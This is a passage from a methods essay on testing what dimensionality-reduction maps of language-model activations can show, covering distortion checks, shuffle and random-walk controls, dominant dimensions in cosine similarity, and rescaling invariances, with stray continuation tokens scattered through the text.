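In the six-activation example, continuity is perfect even though the largest-scale distance is wrong by a factor of ten, so it is misleading to describe continuity as a measure of global structure, as Chicco and colleagues do. A combined score is also hard to interpret, because a value of 0.8 doesn't show which kind of structure the map lost.

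**Local stretching.** *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) presents a software package called distortions. The package estimates how much a map stretches distances around each point, and in which directions, then draws the result as an ellipse. Cartographers use similar ellipses to show how a flat map stretches different parts of the globe.

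They tested the package on two simulated clusters of 500 points, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other. UMAP drew the clusters at similar sizes, as expected from its local rescaling. The ellipses were smaller in the wide cluster, correctly indicating that a given length on the map represented a greater distance in the original space there. An interactive correction partly restored the difference in size.

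On a map of 2,683 blood cells, the ellipses pointed in different directions for different cell types, so one scale bar couldn't apply to the whole map. For a map of activations, the ellipses could show whether short distances in two regions are comparable, but they can't convert the distance between two clusters on the map into a distance in the original space. The package also checks for neighbourhoods that the map broke apart, which is more relevant to distances between clusters.

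*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) presents scDEED, which gives each point a reliability score. For each cell, scDEED lists the map distances to the half of the other cells that are nearest in the original space, in order of original distance. It then lists the map distances to the half that are nearest on the map, in order of map distance. The reliability score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

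scDEED shuffles each gene's values among the cells and repeats the projection to find out what scores a meaningless map would get. It labels a cell's position dubious if the cell's real score is no higher than the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and trustworthy if it is at least as high as the 95th.

Xia and colleagues applied this check to a t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. The check labelled 4.77% of positions dubious. One type of neuron appeared in two separate clusters, one of them made up of dubious positions. The two clusters had nearly indistinguishable gene activity, which supports the dubious label. When the researchers raised perplexity from 40 to 230, the clusters merged and the dubious share fell to 0.51%.

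A "trustworthy" position here is one that scores better than most positions on a map of shuffled data, which is a low standard. Both lists contain map distances, so the score measures order rather than length. All six points in the worked example would get a perfect reliability score.

Researchers can also analyse the nearest-neighbour graph that UMAP builds and ignore the layout. Standard graph methods can pick out representative activations, separate a dense core from its sparse fringe, or find groups whose members are mostly neighbours of each other. Counting the links between two groups is a better test of whether they connect than looking for a gap on the map. But the graph has lost most of the original distances, so it can't support claims about how far apart activations are.

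### Choosing the map with the best score

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations* used trustworthiness to choose among ten UMAP settings for each layer. It then rotated and scaled the chosen map of emotion categories to fit human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. To judge the fit, it shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels fitted as well as the real ones.

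The settings were chosen without using the human ratings, so the choice doesn't bias this test. Choosing the map that best fitted the ratings would have biased it. If ten settings gave independent results, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A valid test of a map chosen that way would have to repeat the selection for every shuffle.

The highest of the ten trustworthiness scores is slightly too optimistic because it partly reflects chance. A researcher can correct for this by choosing settings on one half of the data and reporting the score on the other half. The 0.51% figure for dubious positions in the Hydra map may be too low for the same reason, since Xia and colleagues chose the perplexity that minimised it.

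The number of layers with a significant fit also depended on the projection.

| Model | Layers | Significant with classical MDS | Significant with UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 36 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 17 | 10 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 34 | 34 |

About 5% of layers would pass by chance. Far more than that passed, although neighbouring layers are similar and so aren't independent evidence. The broad arrangement of emotions therefore has good support, but the number of layers that show it is less certain.

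The distances between emotions have much less support. By default, the study defined the distance between two emotions as the accuracy of a classifier trained to distinguish them. In Gemma, average accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer and can't exceed 1, so most pairs were almost equally far apart. The data also varied in about 17 effective dimensions, close to the maximum of 19 for 20 emotions. A two-dimensional map of such data has to create differences in distance that the data doesn't contain, and selecting for trustworthiness doesn't prevent this. The study separately used cosine distances between average activations, with MDS rather than UMAP, and again found the arrangement matched the human ratings.

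### Controls for trajectories

The first control is to calculate the quantity in the original space. For path length, that means adding up angles or straight-line distances. For decay, it means plotting the chosen distance or similarity against the step number. The result shows whether the effect exists in the original space, so the map can't support the claim if the effect is absent and isn't needed if it is present.

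A researcher can test whether a feature of the map is stable by repeating the projection with, say, ten random seeds, several values of n_neighbors and min_dist, and more than one kind of starting layout, and measuring the feature each time. If one path is longer than another in some runs and shorter in others, the map gives no basis for ranking them. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since they may share the same errors.

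Shuffling the order of the activations tests whether the path length depends on that order. The points stay where they are, so this control needs no new map, and it works equally well in the original space. For example, if a trajectory has 11 activations evenly spaced along a 90-degree arc, the path is 90 degrees long in the original order and 360 degrees on average after shuffling. If the activations vary independently around a fixed point, shuffling does not change the path length on average.

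The shuffle test doesn't distinguish directed movement from wandering. Shuffling the order of positions in a high-dimensional random walk with 11 positions lengthens the path by a factor of about 1.9, so a random walk would also pass.

A researcher can compare the real trajectory with random walks that have matched step sizes. For activations of length 1, each walk starts at the real first activation and turns through the same angle as the real trajectory at every step, but in a random direction. The walk therefore has the same path length as the real trajectory, but its displacement, its directness and how quickly its similarity to the start decays can differ.

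This control matters for decay because a random walk also moves away from its starting point at a steady exponential rate. If each step turns through an angle θ in an independent random direction, the expected cosine with the first activation after t steps is

(cos θ)^t

With steps of 10 degrees, the cosine halves about every 45 steps. An exponential fall in similarity is therefore not evidence of a special forgetting process in the model unless it is clearly faster or slower than the fall in the matched walks.

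Completely random directions may be too easy a comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Another option is to keep the real steps and reverse each one with probability one half, which preserves each step's length and the line it lies along. Only shuffling the steps isn't enough, since they add up to the same displacement in any order.

To test a feature of a map, the researcher should replace the real trajectories with simulated ones and repeat the whole projection. Adding the simulated trajectories to the real data instead would change the neighbours of the real activations. If b of N simulations produce a value of the feature at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + N).

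### An order of work

1. Write the claim as a quantity, such as "the summed angle between successive turns is larger in condition A".
2. Choose the distance, the layer, the sampling interval and any averaging before comparing the conditions.
3. Check whether a few dimensions or a shared average dominate the distance, and decide whether to centre or standardise.
4. Calculate the quantity in the original space. Estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole conversations or problems, because activations from the same one are not independent.
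5. Compare the result with shuffled orders and matched random walks.
6. Make the map, choosing settings without reference to the claim.
7. Apply the check that matches the intended reading, using the pairs or groups in the claim.
8. Repeat the map with other seeds, settings and starting layouts, and drop any reading that doesn't survive.
9. Publish the original-space result with the map beside it as an illustration.

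If the claim is only about which activations are neighbours, the fourth step can be a count of neighbours in the original space. The first five steps are enough to test claims about path length and decay, so the map is optional for those.

### A few dimensions can dominate cosine

These checks use distances in the original space as the ground truth. However, cosine distance can be a poor measure of what a model represents, and if so, a map that preserves it would have the same fault.

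Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four older models, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with activations of 768 numbers. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension:

cosine = Σ u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged each dimension's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the later layers, one to five dimensions accounted for most of the average cosine. In the most extreme case, one of XLNet's later layers, random tokens had an average cosine of 0.98, and a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it.

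In XLNet's final layer, the average value in one dimension was 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large value were the same for every token, two tokens with nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of about 0.986, so almost all differences in meaning would fit within a cosine distance of 0.014.

A dimension that varies a lot changes the order of cosine distances, while one that is large but constant compresses them without necessarily reordering them. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. Doing the same to one layer of BERT gave 4.6%. A token's nearest neighbours, and any UMAP map built from them, could therefore depend mostly on one of 768 dimensions.

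Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the models' predicted probabilities changed. The dimensions that contributed most to the cosine did not have a correspondingly large effect, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. Newer models may differ, so researchers should calculate each dimension's share of the cosine for the model and layer they study.

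### When to centre or standardise

Centring suits claims about how activations differ from each other, especially when a large shared part makes every cosine close to 1, but not claims about direction from the original origin. The subtracted average should come from one fixed reference set, because centring two conditions separately removes any difference between their averages.

Standardising subtracts the average and divides each dimension by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that after standardising, cosines matched human judgements of word similarity better, and later layers no longer seemed to represent meaning poorly. This is a good reason to standardise when a few dimensions dominate and nothing suggests they should have more weight.

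The drawback is that standardising enlarges dimensions in which activations barely vary, including any that contain only noise. Whitening also removes correlations between dimensions, and it can enlarge noise more. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) reports a small network in which variance ranged from about 0.015 in one direction to 36.6 in another. Whitening would stretch the first direction about 49 times as much as the second.

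No single preprocessing choice is right for every question. A path-length comparison is more convincing if it holds for raw, centred and standardised activations than if it holds for only one. If the results differ, researchers should state which version their claim is based on, because path length measures a different quantity in each.

### Rescalings that leave the predictions unchanged

Cosine can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale for each coordinate. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple kind of recommendation model, which predicts a user's interest in an item from the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. Doubling one coordinate of every user vector and halving it in every item vector leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. One common training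 objective doesn't determine which scale to use. In a special case, a rescaling that leaves this objective unchanged makes the cosine between any two different items 0.

A second objective, which penalises the user and item vectors separately, does give unique cosines. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the ambiguity disappears when the vectors must have length 1. This is correct if the model itself works with such vectors. Scaling activations to length 1 after training can't solve the problem, because cosine already ignores length. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Dividing each vector's second coordinate by 3 raises the cosine to 0.8, and scaling the results to length 1 doesn't change that.

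Cain applied the same idea to neural networks. If the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ gives the same output for any invertible matrix D. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, one such change altered cosines by 0.13 on average. The average Jaccard similarity between the old and new lists of ten neighbours was 0.72, which corresponds to a change in about 16% of neighbours, not 28% as Cain interprets it. In an image classifier, a stronger rescaling changed the nearest neighbour for about 37% of inputs without changing the predictions.

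The argument applies less directly to the residual stream of a transformer. Many language models divide each activation by the root mean square of its entries before a layer uses it. A rotation changes neither the root mean square nor any cosine. Stretching one dimension changes the root mean square by a different factor for each activation, so adjusting the next matrix can't fully cancel the stretch. Cain notes that normalisation layers and residual connections may restrict the possible rescalings, but did not test whether either does.

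### Cosines between unembeddings

The argument is stronger for unembeddings, the vectors a language model uses to score each possible next token. The model takes the inner product of its final activation with each unembedding, then converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. Adding the same vector to every unembedding adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

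*Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) shows that adding the same vector to every unembedding can make the cosine between two different unembeddings a and b either 1 or −1 without changing any probability. Adding −(a + b)/2 turns a and b into (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which point in opposite directions. Adding −a + (b − a)/2 turns them into (b − a)/2 and 3(b − a)/2, which point in the same direction.

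Centring the unembeddings removes this ambiguity, but their cosines still don't show which tokens can be likely at the same time. In one of Nielsen's examples with centred vectors, two labels with a cosine of 0.8 can never tie for first place, because a third label between them always scores higher. Two others with a cosine of about −0.6 can tie.

Nielsen and Grivas (2026) show in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that, for a softmax model, the cosines between differences of unembeddings determine which rankings of the labels are possible. For a classifier that accepts or rejects each label separately, the cosines between the unembeddings themselves determine which combinations of labels are possible.

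These results don't cover cosines between activations, because adding a vector to every activation generally changes the probabilities. They do affect maps that mix activations with unembeddings, such as the addition map with its ten digit landmarks. Shifting all the unembeddings would change their cosines with each other and with the activations, so it could move the landmarks without changing the model's answers.

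*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, draws on the general principle that a measure of similarity between representations should not change under transformations that leave the model's output distribution unchanged. Cosine between unembeddings can change under such transformations, and cosine between activations stays the same only under those that preserve angles, such as rotations.

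### Structure that the model may not use

Even a map that preserves cosine distance perfectly shows only how activations are arranged. Later layers may depend on only a few directions, so two activations can be far apart by cosine and lead to the same output, or close together and lead to different ones. This is a practical concern, because Timkey and van Schijndel found a mismatch between a dimension's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions.

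Testing whether a model uses a structure requires changing the activations and observing the output. The affective-representations study did this by adding directions between emotions, which its classifiers had found, to the activations of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Three people rated the emotional tone of 80 sentences without knowing which direction had produced each one. The study reports that the directions shifted the tone of the text. This is evidence that the model uses those directions, but it doesn't show that the cosine distances between emotions affect its behaviour. To test that, a researcher would have to move activations by different angles and check whether larger angles produce larger changes in the output.
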